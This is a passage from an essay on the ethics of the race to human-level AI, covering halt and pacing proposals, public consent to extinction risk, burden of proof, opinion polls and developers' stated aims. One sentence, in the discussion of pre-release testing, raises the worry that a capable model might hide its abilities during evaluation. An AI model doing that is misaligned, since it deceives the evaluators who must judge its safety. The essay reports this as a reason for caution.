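Amodei's evidence that it works is partly anecdotal. When a recruit picks Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. There is also a recent public example. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures on how quickly the company's models were improving. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the urgency of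 shared safety measures outweighed the help this gave competitors. Anthropic published its own figures in reply within weeks. This shows that rivals can copy one another's openness, but publishing the figures didn't require either company to slow down.

But a careful developer can also speed up the race, even through its safety work. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred point to the method of training a model to give more of the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Researchers valued it as a way to align AI with human wishes, but it arguably also made AI useful enough to sell. Anthropic has since gone well beyond safety research. Its Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in Raschka's comparison, and Amodei writes that the field has sped up mainly because AI plays a growing role in building its successors, including at Anthropic.

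Nobody can test whether the world would be safer if Anthropic hadn't existed for the past six years. But a leading company sets much of the pace, so it can't treat that pace as outside its control. The assumption that Anthropic does little to speed up development was much more plausible when it was a small newcomer than it is now that others are trying to catch up with it.

### Inevitability and the other side's reasons

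Even if it is accurate, the prediction that others will build human-level AI anyway may be part of the reason they do. A sound bank can fail in a similar way when its customers expect one another to withdraw their money, because each then has good reason to withdraw too. In the case of AI, a Chinese official who reads that democracies must lead has a reason to fund Chinese developers, and their progress then confirms American fears.

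Some of the same companies call only some AI developments inevitable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help, "is not inevitable". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what is profitable. He also observes that Anthropic is winning the race that its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants to slow. That is a reason to let somebody else decide how fast the leader may go, though it doesn't make Amodei wrong.

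Every participant can also use the race to justify taking part. Amodei fears authoritarian governments. Van Belle fears profit-seeking companies, and many people would say Amodei's is one. A Chinese developer could say that American companies are reckless and that its own government supervises it more closely. These claims can't all be true, but each would lead whoever believes it to build faster. Careful and careless developers can both make this argument, so an outsider can't use it to tell which of them should be in the race.

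Van Belle compares the situation with that of the American scientists who worked on the atomic bomb because they feared that Nazi Germany would get one first. The comparison is apt, but it may not help his case. Fear of a rival was a serious reason to start the project, but the work continued after that reason was gone. Germany never came close to a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project in late 1944 after learning that the Germans had given up, but most of his colleagues stayed, and the United States used the bomb on Japan.

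### What an agreement would involve

If each side races only because the other does, both could be better off with a way to stop together. A binding rule that held everyone to the careful developer's standard would reduce the risk in the example to 10%, lower than in any row of the table.

The most detailed plan for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (November 2025) describe what the prohibition that tens of thousands of people had called for might look like. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They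 therefore want the two countries to lead a coalition that eventually covers the world, run by a council with only those two as members at first.

The coalition would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing AI. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the few factories that make them. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, or their equivalent outside a monitored site. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 16 chips would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster could break the rules only slowly.

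Limits on chips wouldn't be enough if researchers kept finding ways to train better models with fewer operations, so the coalition would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or that would make cheating easier to hide. It would use export controls, sanctions and visa bans to put pressure on countries that refused to join, and would disrupt their projects if necessary.

Scher and colleagues concede that the halt might last decades, that people would lose the benefits of better AI in the meantime, and that the United States would give up its lead. Inspections could leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They also accept that the powers needed to enforce a halt create some risk of authoritarian abuse, though they think it smaller than the risk on the present course. The loss of benefits may be the most serious of these drawbacks for anyone who counts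 only people alive today, because more than a billion of them would die during a twenty-year halt at present rates. Scher and colleagues reply that no other industry would accept a 10% chance of killing everyone.

The plan also becomes harder to enforce over time, because as methods improve, a run small enough to escape notice can produce a more capable model. When Scher and colleagues wrote the plan, many models near the frontier had used only slightly more than 10²⁴ operations. In a brief comment, a pseudonymous reader, backslashN, worries that Anthropic's low figures are bad news for any agreement that relies on watching large computers. Scher and colleagues had themselves warned that better methods could weaken their scheme.

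They also say the political will doesn't yet exist. Sterri and Skjelbred think it might come from workers who lose their jobs to AI, and they even consider speeding up automation to provoke them, though they grant that this is ethically dubious. Speeding up automation also uncomfortably resembles the race itself, since it means doing harm now in the hope of being well placed to prevent a worse harm.

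### Pacing

Developers have begun to discuss slowing AI research rather than halting it. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank. The letter's central condition, according to Fortune (2026), is that someone must be able to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

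Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each company, a step Anthropic has accepted without waiting for others. Companies in democracies would then coordinate on safety standards and limits, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment.

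If China is three to nine months behind, the United States can't slow down by a year or two and be sure of staying ahead, unless export controls widen the gap or China slows down too. Amodei wants to pursue both, but tighter controls make the United States look more like an opponent seeking a permanent advantage, which could make it harder to persuade China to cooperate.

Companies would also need to agree on what to limit. Pachocki proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before developers train it further to do useful tasks. Each company would promise not to go below a given loss until people could understand and monitor AI well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf and published the company's own curve, but he sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit, including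 that it leaves out whatever a model learns in later training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that a company could cheat, for example by building a very capable model that never used the letter Z and so predicted ordinary text poorly relative to its other abilities. They would still welcome such a limit as part of a larger scheme.

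Another approach is to limit what companies do with their chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want each company to log all its computing and publish how much goes into making AI more capable. In their illustration, that share falls from 66% to 20%, while 51% of computing goes to serving customers. A company could therefore slow its research and still earn money. They think simple disclosures would be too easy to falsify, but stricter audits could keep the error to about 6%.

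None of this yet requires anyone to slow down. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman described to employees three proposals the industry has discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will struggle to get every leading developer to agree. Still, a company can't easily claim that nothing can slow the race while its chief scientist is proposing where to set the limit.

### What the race could justify

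When others are racing to build human-level AI, a careful developer can have a good reason to take part if it really is safer than they are and doesn't speed up the race much. That reason lasts only as long as the race does. It can justify keeping up with a rival, but it doesn't show that human-level AI is worth having.

Anyone who relies on this reason also takes on a duty to try to end the race. If they are building human-level AI only because others are, they should welcome a reliable way for everyone to stop and be willing to give something up to get it. For an AI company, that could mean opening its computing records to inspectors, supporting laws that bind it as tightly as its competitors, and saying in advance what evidence of a rival's restraint would lead it to hold back too.

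Amodei accepts part of this duty, since he argues for binding limits and has let evaluators in. But he also calls a halt undesirable for three reasons, and two of them would still apply under a perfectly verified agreement with China. He thinks the benefits are great and that developers can build AI safely. So he would want to build AI even without a race, and he would have to defend that choice to people who would rather wait.

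## Who must agree before such a risk is taken?

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, judges the leading AI companies by comparing them to a taxi driver. The driver is taking a woman and her two closest relatives towards a canal bridge, which has begun to lift for a ship. He asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström thinks any sane passenger would decline. But the driver did at least ask, whereas Sam Altman has asked few or perhaps none of the eight billion people whose lives OpenAI may be risking.

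The risk of the jump far outweighs its benefit, so the case doesn't yet show that consent matters in its own right. Suppose instead that one passenger is having a heart attack, the hospital is across the canal, and waiting would raise his risk of dying by ten percentage points. Jumping would then cause 0.04 deaths on average, counting the driver's, and prevent 0.1. The driver should still ask the passengers, because he has time to, and because the two healthy ones would be risking their lives for someone else. They would probably say yes. If they said no, most people would think that the expected saving of lives didn't entitle him to jump.

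### From a veto to a majority

In medicine, informed consent means that a doctor explains a treatment and its dangers, and the patient can refuse. Häggström doubts that this rule can govern projects that affect everyone, and cites a dilemma from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If every affected person has a veto, almost no large project can go ahead, and technological progress stops. If they don't, some people cannot opt out, and Hansson thinks it is then wrong to speak of informed consent.

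Häggström therefore asks for collective consent through democratic means. He thinks the companies would need it even if they avoided catastrophe, because success would still upend the labour market and most of society. He later specified in *Full speed ahead!* that he thinks it reasonable to ask for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which even he considers a bit much.

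A 60% majority would be nearly five billion people, and no institution could ask that many. Roughly three in ten people are under 18, so somebody else would have to answer for them. Even if everyone could be asked, a majority vote would still be open to objection in principle. If two of the three passengers vote to jump, the third can still object that it is her life. Outvoting people on ordinary laws can be justified because the losers can campaign and win next time. That justification fails if the decision might leave nobody alive to hold another vote. Approval by a majority is much better than approval by a handful of executives, but it can't do everything that a patient's own consent does.

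### Driving, flying and other everyday risks

People constantly endanger others without asking. About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year, many of them pedestrians, and aircraft occasionally crash into houses. Häggström accepts that some risks are too small to need anyone's permission. He wouldn't object to a manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of killing him, and he notes that even crossing a street could start a chain of events that ends in disaster.

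Contractualists judge an act by whether it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and they have had trouble with these everyday risks. T. M. Scanlon compares people's complaints one at a time and doesn't add them up. This protects individuals from being sacrificed for the minor convenience of millions. But it seems to forbid air travel, because a man killed in his kitchen by falling wreckage loses far more than any passenger gains by arriving early. Some contractualists therefore compare people's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. The man in the kitchen ran a tiny risk, and in return he had the benefits of air travel, including planes that delivered his mail and might one day have brought him a donated kidney.

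For superintelligence, this test gives different results for different people, because an early launch suits the old and the sick better than the young and healthy. Contractualists would have to decide which group has the stronger complaint, and neither group has asked an AI company to make that decision.

Hansson himself thinks that everyone has a claim not to be endangered by others, but that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that benefits that person. Neighbours who drive past each other's houses, for example, endanger one another, but driving lets them all get to work.

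The race to superintelligence is hard to see as an exchange of this kind. A farmer in Bolivia poses no comparable danger to anyone at OpenAI. She might eventually share in the cures, but the company's investors can sell their shares at a profit long before she knows whether she will. Road and air travel have also become safer partly because investigators study crashes and engineers fix the causes, which would be impossible after an accident that killed everyone.

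A nervous traveller can take the train instead of flying, but nobody can opt out of living within reach of a superintelligence. More than a billion people now use AI, but this counts for little as consent to it, as Lazar (2024) explains in *Governing the Algorithmic City*. If enough other people accept something that affects everyone, a person who refuses is affected anyway and loses whatever small benefit came with accepting. Using a chatbot to write a cover letter therefore shows only that a person would rather have the letter than go without it.

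Small risks also add up. Aaronson calls the highest extinction risk a person would accept from AI development their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. To keep the total risk for all 35 below 2%, each could carry only about 0.06%. Several companies are releasing models, and nobody is dividing a total acceptable risk among them.

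Driving isn't really an example of risk without consent, either. Pedestrians can't veto a particular car, but voters can change the rules for driving through their legislatures, which already set speed limits and require licences and insurance.

### People waiting for a cure

Waiting for consent also harms people who were never asked whether they agreed to wait. A man who dies of Parkinson's disease in 2035, for example, might have lived if somebody had built superintelligence in 2030. Bostrom's calculation includes such deaths caused by delay.

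One common answer is that failing to help people is less serious than endangering them. A surgeon may not take a kidney by force, even if another patient will die without it. This is a good defence of a developer who decides not to build, but a weaker defence of a government that forbids everyone to build, because the government is stopping people who are offering to help. If a majority made up of healthy people voted to wait thirty years, they would be deciding for the sick, much as a majority that voted to launch would be deciding for people who wanted to wait.

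The needs of the sick don't give a company the right to decide alone whether to take the risk. Ambulances may go through red lights because lawmakers, not drivers, weighed the patient's need against the danger to everyone else at the junction and allowed it. Similarly, illness is a reason for the public to accept some risk, perhaps sooner than healthy people would like. It would also help to ask patients directly, since some would take almost any gamble, while others may be more cautious because they have children.

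### What authorises an AI company?

Suppose a chemist, worried about children's teeth, secretly adds fluoride to a town's reservoir at the right dose. The children benefit, but the townspeople can still complain that nobody could check the dose or stop her, and that nobody had put her in charge of the water.

Lazar, a political philosopher, separates these complaints into three requirements for the use of power. Substantive justification concerns what the power is for, and the chemist meets this requirement. Procedural legitimacy concerns how she uses it, including whether people can see what she is doing, challenge it and hold her to account. Proper authority concerns who she is and whether she has the right to make this decision. Lazar's general rule in *Automatic Authorities* (2024) is that the more an institution pervades people's lives, the more important it is that its authority comes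 from those people.

Lazar draws on three democratic values to explain why good results aren't enough. Even if someone with unchecked power uses it well, the people under him are less free, because he might later interfere with them wrongly. They also aren't his equals, since he alone decides. And they aren't governing themselves, because he has settled the terms on which they live together.

AI researchers trying to align models with human values are working mainly on substantive justification. Lazar asks what makes the companies think they have democratic authority to pursue such a disruptive technology. He also doubts that systems nobody can fully inspect could meet even basic procedural standards, such as having public rules.

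A company could reply that inventors don't need a mandate, since nobody voted for the printing press or the smartphone. Lazar's requirements are also strictest for power that governs people by setting and enforcing the rules they live under, and a company that trains a model isn't yet governing anyone. Lazar and Pascal (2024) partly answer this in *AGI and Democracy* by arguing that a machine better than most people at every mental task would probably also be better at designing and enforcing rules. Schools, workplaces and government agencies would be tempted to give it that job, and then to let it choose their priorities. Lazar and Pascal fear that people would give up democracy absent-mindedly rather than lose it to a rogue machine.

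That is a prediction, and voters might resist at any stage. A simpler reason to treat this invention differently is that liability, which normally comes with the freedom to invent, wouldn't work. A company whose phones catch fire has to compensate the people who are burned, but a company whose AI killed everyone couldn't compensate anyone, so it needs permission in advance.

Lazar does allow for emergencies, in which unaccountable power may be the only way to meet a grave and urgent threat. A developer who fears that an authoritarian state will build superintelligence first could claim to face such an emergency. But Lazar adds that overriding people's objections is unnecessary if there is a reasonable way to resolve them. OpenAI published its charter in 2018, which left it a good deal of time to seek a mandate.

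A mandate would also protect the developers. Lazar argues that people who authorise someone to govern them share responsibility for her honest mistakes, provided she follows the proper procedures. A company that acts on its own judgement can't share the blame in this way.

Some AI companies have invited the public to contribute, and Lazar and Pascal credit them for it. But a company that accepts suggestions still sets the agenda and decides which topics are open to them. It could ask the public how its chatbot should discuss abortion, for example, without asking whether to build the next model. *The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) uses Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder" of participation, which rises from manipulation through consultation to citizen control, and reports that conventional AI practice rarely gets beyond consultation.

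Lazar and Pascal want the public to approve AGI before anyone builds it, and they want safeguards afterwards. If the public did choose to build it, Lazar and Pascal would want a well-funded public developer alongside the private ones. They cite human cloning as proof that societies can decline a technology. Cloning is a real precedent, but it was easier to decline than AGI would be, because few companies stood to earn billions from it and no government feared losing a war without it.

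### Who has to prove what

When nobody knows how large a risk is, the side that has to prove its case will usually lose. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, places this burden on developers. Klotz interprets the precautionary principle as a requirement, rather than a ban: people who want to take an action that threatens serious or irreversible harm must show that the risks are manageable. Häggström agrees. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) go further in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They argue that the precautionary principle and the human right to life together already oblige states under international law to regulate AI's threat to humanity, even though scientists disagree about how likely that threat is.

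Klotz suggests that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that endangers the species that has it. Horseshoe crabs have survived for over 450 million years without it, while humans have existed for about 300,000 years and have already invented several ways to cause their own extinction. Klotz suggests that even a well-aligned AGI might inherit this problem.

This evidence is weak, as Klotz partly concedes. Humans are a sample of one, the comparison selects lineages that happened to survive, and machines may differ from animals. Longevity also isn't what most people want from AI or from life. But the argument about the burden of proof depends only on a serious possibility of irreversible harm, so it doesn't require the comparison with crabs.

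The usual objection to precaution is that it can forbid every option, including doing nothing. Klotz considers the strongest objection to the paper's argument to be a version of this, that a very intelligent species might prevent its own extinction, for example by deflecting an asteroid. The reply is that no species has yet managed this, and that humans seem to create such dangers faster than they learn to control them. That reply works fairly well for asteroids, which rarely threaten anyone, but less well for disease. So the burden of proof can't fall entirely on developers. Someone who proposes a thirty-year wait should also have to show that it would make the launch much safer.

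Giving developers the burden of proof does not settle how much they must prove. The usual standard in civil courts, that a claim is more likely true than not, would allow a 49% chance of killing everyone. Requiring 99% certainty of safety would still allow a 1% risk, the same as the taxi driver's. Häggström calculates that even a one-in-a-million risk would mean 8,000 deaths on average, although he is wary of relying on such calculations when probabilities are tiny.

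He also thinks that companies' current pre-release tests can't meet any serious standard. No finite number of tests covers every situation a model will face. A capable model might hide its abilities during testing. If a model were dangerously good at manipulating people, the staff testing it would be exposed before anyone knew. If he is right, putting the burden of proof on developers means banning the most powerful systems for now. That is a major sacrifice, but the alternative is to ask the public to prove that systems only the companies can examine are dangerous.

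The Manhattan Project offers a precedent for insiders judging their own evidence. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, its physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, and the test went ahead. A small group had decided in secret, on behalf of everyone alive, that the risk was low enough. Häggström quotes their report as saying that further work was "highly desirable", but the report he cites dates from 1946, so its wording is weak evidence of how sure they felt on the day of the test.

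### A petition and a poll

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. As Hardin (2026) recounts in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until there was "strong public buy-in". The requirement for public support is unusual because it would apply even to a system that scientists considered safe. News reports could easily leave this requirement out. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), for example, opened by describing a ban until the technology can be deployed safely.

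The signatories had little else in common. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders, a papal adviser and five Nobel laureates. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures, but another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. In practice it is a ban that lasts until certain conditions are met, and the statement leaves those conditions vague. It doesn't specify how many people must agree for buy-in to be "strong", who would measure it, or whether Americans could give it for everyone else.

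The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatures, and the Future of Life Institute later listed about 134,000, which is fewer than two people per 100,000 worldwide. A petition can show that some people object strongly, but not how many would agree if asked.

The institute released a poll at the same time, which is better evidence. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October, before the statement came out. Respondents read descriptions of "expert-level AI", which works independently and matches skilled experts at a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman AI", which far exceeds the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. Both descriptions mentioned large benefits and serious risks. The second also mentioned that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level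 AI within months or even weeks, which may have made some respondents more cautious.

In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 17% of respondents wanted nobody ever to develop expert-level AI, and 40% wanted developers to wait for proof that it was safe and controllable. For superhuman AI, the figures were 30% and 34%, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, whose publisher receives donations from the institute. Only 5% wanted either kind developed "as quickly as possible".

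The institute's president, Max Tegmark, overstated the result when he concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, because the 95% includes people who were unsure and people who would leave development to normal business. But the poll does show that most respondents hadn't consented to the present course, and that proof of safety wouldn't satisfy everyone. If the 30% who said "never" meant it, support for superhuman AI couldn't rise above 70%, however good the evidence became.

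Consent also has to be informed. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI can already do, and 79% of the highest scorers considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the lowest scorers. This is evidence against the suggestion, sometimes made by supporters of AI, that opposition comes from ignorance. People who rated their own knowledge highly were less worried, as were those who worked in AI, 52% of whom supported unrestricted development. AI workers may understand the technology better than others, but they also have more to gain from it.

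When Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, respondents most often chose international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. AI companies came fourth. Many people apparently want someone other than the developers to decide, but they may not want to vote on it themselves.

### The question in court

Opponents can also ask a court to stop a company. They might argue that building such a dangerous system is an unfair business practice, and cite company leaders' warnings as evidence. Häggström notes, for example, that in 2023 Amodei put the risk of catastrophe at 10–25%.

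A lawsuit lets people with no influence over a company demand an answer from it, which is valuable when no legislature has decided the matter. But a judge applying business law would have to decide whether the company had treated customers or competitors unfairly, so a ruling in its favor wouldn't mean that anyone had agreed to the risk.

### Ways for the public to agree

Several institutions could give or refuse consent on the public's behalf, and each has a different weakness.

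| Form of consent | Who decides | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election | A country's voters | They can remove a government | AI is one issue among dozens |
| Legislation | Elected representatives | Binding rules that they can amend | Lobbying, and no force abroad |
| Referendum | A country's voters | A direct answer to one question | Allows only yes or no |
| Citizens' assembly | Residents chosen at random | Time to hear evidence and argue | Usually only advises |
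| Treaty | Governments | Rules that cross borders | Some signatories have no mandate from their own people |

Häggström wants elections in which AI risk is at the centre of the campaign and voters are well informed about it. This would be a big improvement, but a US election would still leave out nearly everyone. About 155 million people voted in the 2024 presidential election, less than 2% of humanity.

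Only a treaty could cover most of the people at risk. Druzin and colleagues describe the Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention as the first binding international treaty on the technology's risks, but the convention doesn't specifically address extinction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement does, though its council would start with only the United States and China, which have about a fifth of the world's people. Two governments have a much stronger case for acting on everyone's behalf when they agree to hold back than when they agree to launch, because a halt leaves other countries free to argue for a different decision later.

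These methods work better together. Before Ireland changed its constitution on abortion in 2018, a citizens' assembly of 99 randomly chosen people heard evidence over several months and made recommendations. A parliamentary committee considered them, the country voted, and the legislature then passed a detailed law. For AI, countries could hold assemblies first, and their parliaments could then vote on a treaty that set a maximum risk and named the body that would judge whether a developer had stayed within it. Poor countries would need a real part in writing the treaty, or they would only be accepting terms that rich countries had already agreed on.

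Patients can change their minds until the operation begins, and the public should be able to do the same. Legislatures could require separate permission to do research, to train a superintelligence and to launch it, and could let permission lapse if the evidence got worse. It might be too late to withdraw consent after a launch, so people would have to decide beforehand, using evidence that is now mostly held by the companies asking for permission.

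## Must developers say what future they intend?

People who are asked to permit a project need to know what it is for. The moral philosopher William MacAskill told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that many companies want to build AGI but have almost nothing to say about what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. He called the vision they are heading towards "just a void". This is a little harsh on Amodei, who has described a decade of cures in some detail. MacAskill also admitted that he has no idea what that good society looks like, which makes it harder to insist that a company must know.

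A company could owe the public a stated purpose, such as curing disease, or a full vision of the future it intends and how it plans to get there. The case for demanding a purpose is much stronger.

### Why silence is a problem

A villager who is told only that a dam will benefit the region can't object that most of its electricity will go to one aluminium smelter. But an office worker who knows that a company aims to automate nearly all paid work can ask what will replace her wages, or vote for someone who would tax the company.

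When a developer states its aim, outsiders can also notice if the aim changes. In its 2016 tax filing, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". Willison found that the company dropped this sentence in 2018. The deletion gave people a reason to ask whether OpenAI had become secretive, though it doesn't prove that it had. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* calls drifting from a social mission to financial self-interest a "time-tested habit" of corporations.

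Shared aims can help people work together. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI*, worry that scientists who think AI is a lost cause will leave its development to others. They cite a 2023 survey of 232 scientists in which nearly three times as many were concerned as were excited about generative AI in daily life. Climate campaigners have argued that people need a clear path to a good outcome as well as warnings, and Schneier and Sanders think the same is true of AI. Their examples of beneficial uses include translation for neglected languages, AI-assisted public deliberation and the prediction of protein structures.

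None of these examples requires human-level AI, so they support a positive vision for AI without supporting the companies' main project. Schneier and Sanders conclude that "we cannot create a positive future without a vision of what it looks like". They want scientists to reform the industry, resist harmful uses, use AI responsibly and prepare institutions for its effects, but scientists could do all of that without such a vision.

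Developers may also make better decisions if they have to say what they are building towards. A team committed to helping doctors diagnose disease knows which tests matter and which features it can leave out. This is plausible, but the best evidence for it comes from outside AI.

### Trials and impact statements

Before researchers test a drug on people, they write a protocol that states the question, the treatment and the primary outcome, which is the main result they will use to judge whether the drug works. An ethics committee has to approve the protocol, and leading medical journals generally refuse to publish a trial unless the researchers registered it publicly by the time they enrolled the first patient. These requirements make it harder for researchers to look through the results and then claim they were testing for whatever turned out best.

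Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials of treatments for heart disease in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015). Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had begun to register their plans in advance, only 2 did. Other things changed in the same period, so registration may explain only part of the drop. Registration also works only if someone checks that researchers followed their plans. Ben Goldacre's COMPare project checked 67 trials in leading journals and found that only 9 had reported their outcomes exactly as planned.

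The United States has a similar rule for projects that could damage the environment. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, a federal agency that plans or permits a major project must publish the project's purpose, likely effects and alternatives, including not going ahead.

The wording of the purpose matters because it determines which alternatives count. When the city of Marion, Illinois, wanted to dam a creek, the Army Corps of Engineers defined the purpose as supplying Marion and a neighbouring water district from a single source. That ruled out finding a separate source for each. In *Simmons v. US Army Corps of Engineers* (1997), a federal appeals court held that this definition was too narrow. OpenAI's mission to ensure that AGI benefits humanity has the same defect, because it makes AGI part of the aim and so no narrower tool can be an alternative. A company whose stated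 aim was curing disease would have to explain why specialised AI wouldn't do.

Impact statements have weaknesses too. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that the law forbids uninformed decisions rather than unwise ones, so an agency can publish a statement that predicts serious harm and go ahead with the project anyway. The federal Council on Environmental Quality also found in 2020 that the process took four and a half years on average. At that pace, a statement begun in December 2026 would appear in mid-2031, years after Lifland and colleagues expect AI to overtake the best human researchers.

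The duties to explain a clinical trial and to prepare an impact statement both apply to a particular project. Researchers planning a cancer trial have to explain how they will treat several hundred patients, but they don't have to describe a society without cancer. These precedents therefore support a duty to state a given system's purpose, expected effects and alternatives, but give little support to a duty to publish a vision of the future. The impact statement is the closer match because it covers lasting harm to people who never chose to take part, whereas patients can leave a trial.

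### The case for leaving the future open

Michael Faraday discovered how to generate electricity with a moving magnet about fifty years before power stations sold it for lighting. Engineers built the internet's forerunner largely so that researchers could share computers. In neither case had anyone agreed in advance on later uses such as refrigerators or online banking. Friedrich Hayek defended such open-ended progress in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), arguing that much of the value of freedom lies in uses nobody can foresee. He concluded that a society that permits only what it already knows to be beneficial will lose most of the benefits.

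Hayek's argument is a good reason not to make every inventor explain herself, but it applies only when mistakes are small enough to learn from. When bad wiring burned down a house, electricians could wire the next one better. Hayek was also defending a society where countless people pursue different aims and no one settles the outcome for everyone. But the few companies building human-level AI are pursuing much the same thing, and some of their leaders have warned that it could end in catastrophe.

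Forecasts of how people will use a technology are usually wrong. In 1878 Thomas Edison listed dictation first among the uses of his phonograph and music only fourth. In his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, the mathematician John von Neumann wrote that he thought most first guesses about the effects of new technology are wrong and that it would be unreasonable to demand a complete recipe for safety in advance. He expected safety to come from a long series of small, correct decisions. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes the essay at length.

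But developers can state what they intend without predicting what will happen. Edison could honestly say that he was building a dictation machine and then change his mind when customers wanted songs. Von Neumann's point is a stronger objection to the hope that stating a purpose will prevent harm. Nielsen describes how refrigerator makers replaced ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, with chemicals called CFCs. Their purpose was clear and good, and they achieved it, but scientists took decades to understand that CFCs were also destroying the ozone layer.

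Another objection is that no company should choose everyone's future. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people differ too much for any single society to be best for all of them. He thought the nearest thing to a utopia would be a framework in which people could form and leave their own communities. AI companies and governments already face this problem when they promise to serve the public interest. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* finds that the apparent consensus on that promise hides disagreement about what it requires. A company that had to define a good future for eight billion people might well publish an empty statement or describe a future that only its founders wanted.

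Still, a company shapes the future even if it keeps quiet about its aims. If its products replace most office workers, those workers lose their jobs whether or not the company ever described that as a goal. Publishing the goal at least lets them argue against it beforehand. Nozick's framework also relies on people being free to leave, and nobody could leave a world that contained superintelligence.

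The most serious objection is that people have used detailed utopias to excuse terrible harm. Karl Popper warned in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that rebuilding society from a blueprint tends to lead to dictatorship, because the planners have to silence anyone who objects. He preferred "piecemeal engineering", or tackling the most urgent evils one by one.

A wonderful enough future can also seem to justify almost any sacrifice, much as the acceptable risk in Bostrom's simplest model rises with the length of the lives promised. Popper's warning is a strong reason not to demand blueprints, and a reason to distrust any that companies offer. But a vague promise can excuse sacrifices at least as well as a detailed one, because nobody can ever show that it has failed.

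### Wise and foolish optimism

Nielsen, a scientist, wrote a book about neural networks and later considered taking it offline because he had begun to doubt that such work was wise. He fears that science will one day discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple methods that would let a small group do catastrophic damage, and that superintelligence would speed up their discovery. Making the AI obedient wouldn't remove this danger, since a doomsday cult could use an obedient system.

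He defends optimism anyway, because he thinks optimists make the future. He distinguishes wise optimists, who accept the danger and work to overcome it, from foolish ones, who deny it, like a cancer patient who decides to stay positive and ignores the diagnosis.

Nielsen also explains why visions have so much influence. He uses the term "hyper-entity" for a future object that people have imagined but not yet built. Flying machines and contraceptive pills were once hyper-entities, and AGI is one now. He describes parties in San Francisco full of people who have organised their lives around AGI, even though it doesn't exist yet. He thinks other ideas, such as linking computers to the immune system, would also advance much faster if as many talented people believed in them as strongly.

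The idea of AGI has brought together thousands of researchers and vast sums of money. This supports Schneier and Sanders's view that a shared aim is powerful, but it also shows that people can unite around an aim whether or not it is wise. MacAskill complains that these people agree on the machine they want to build but have hardly discussed the world they want it to produce.

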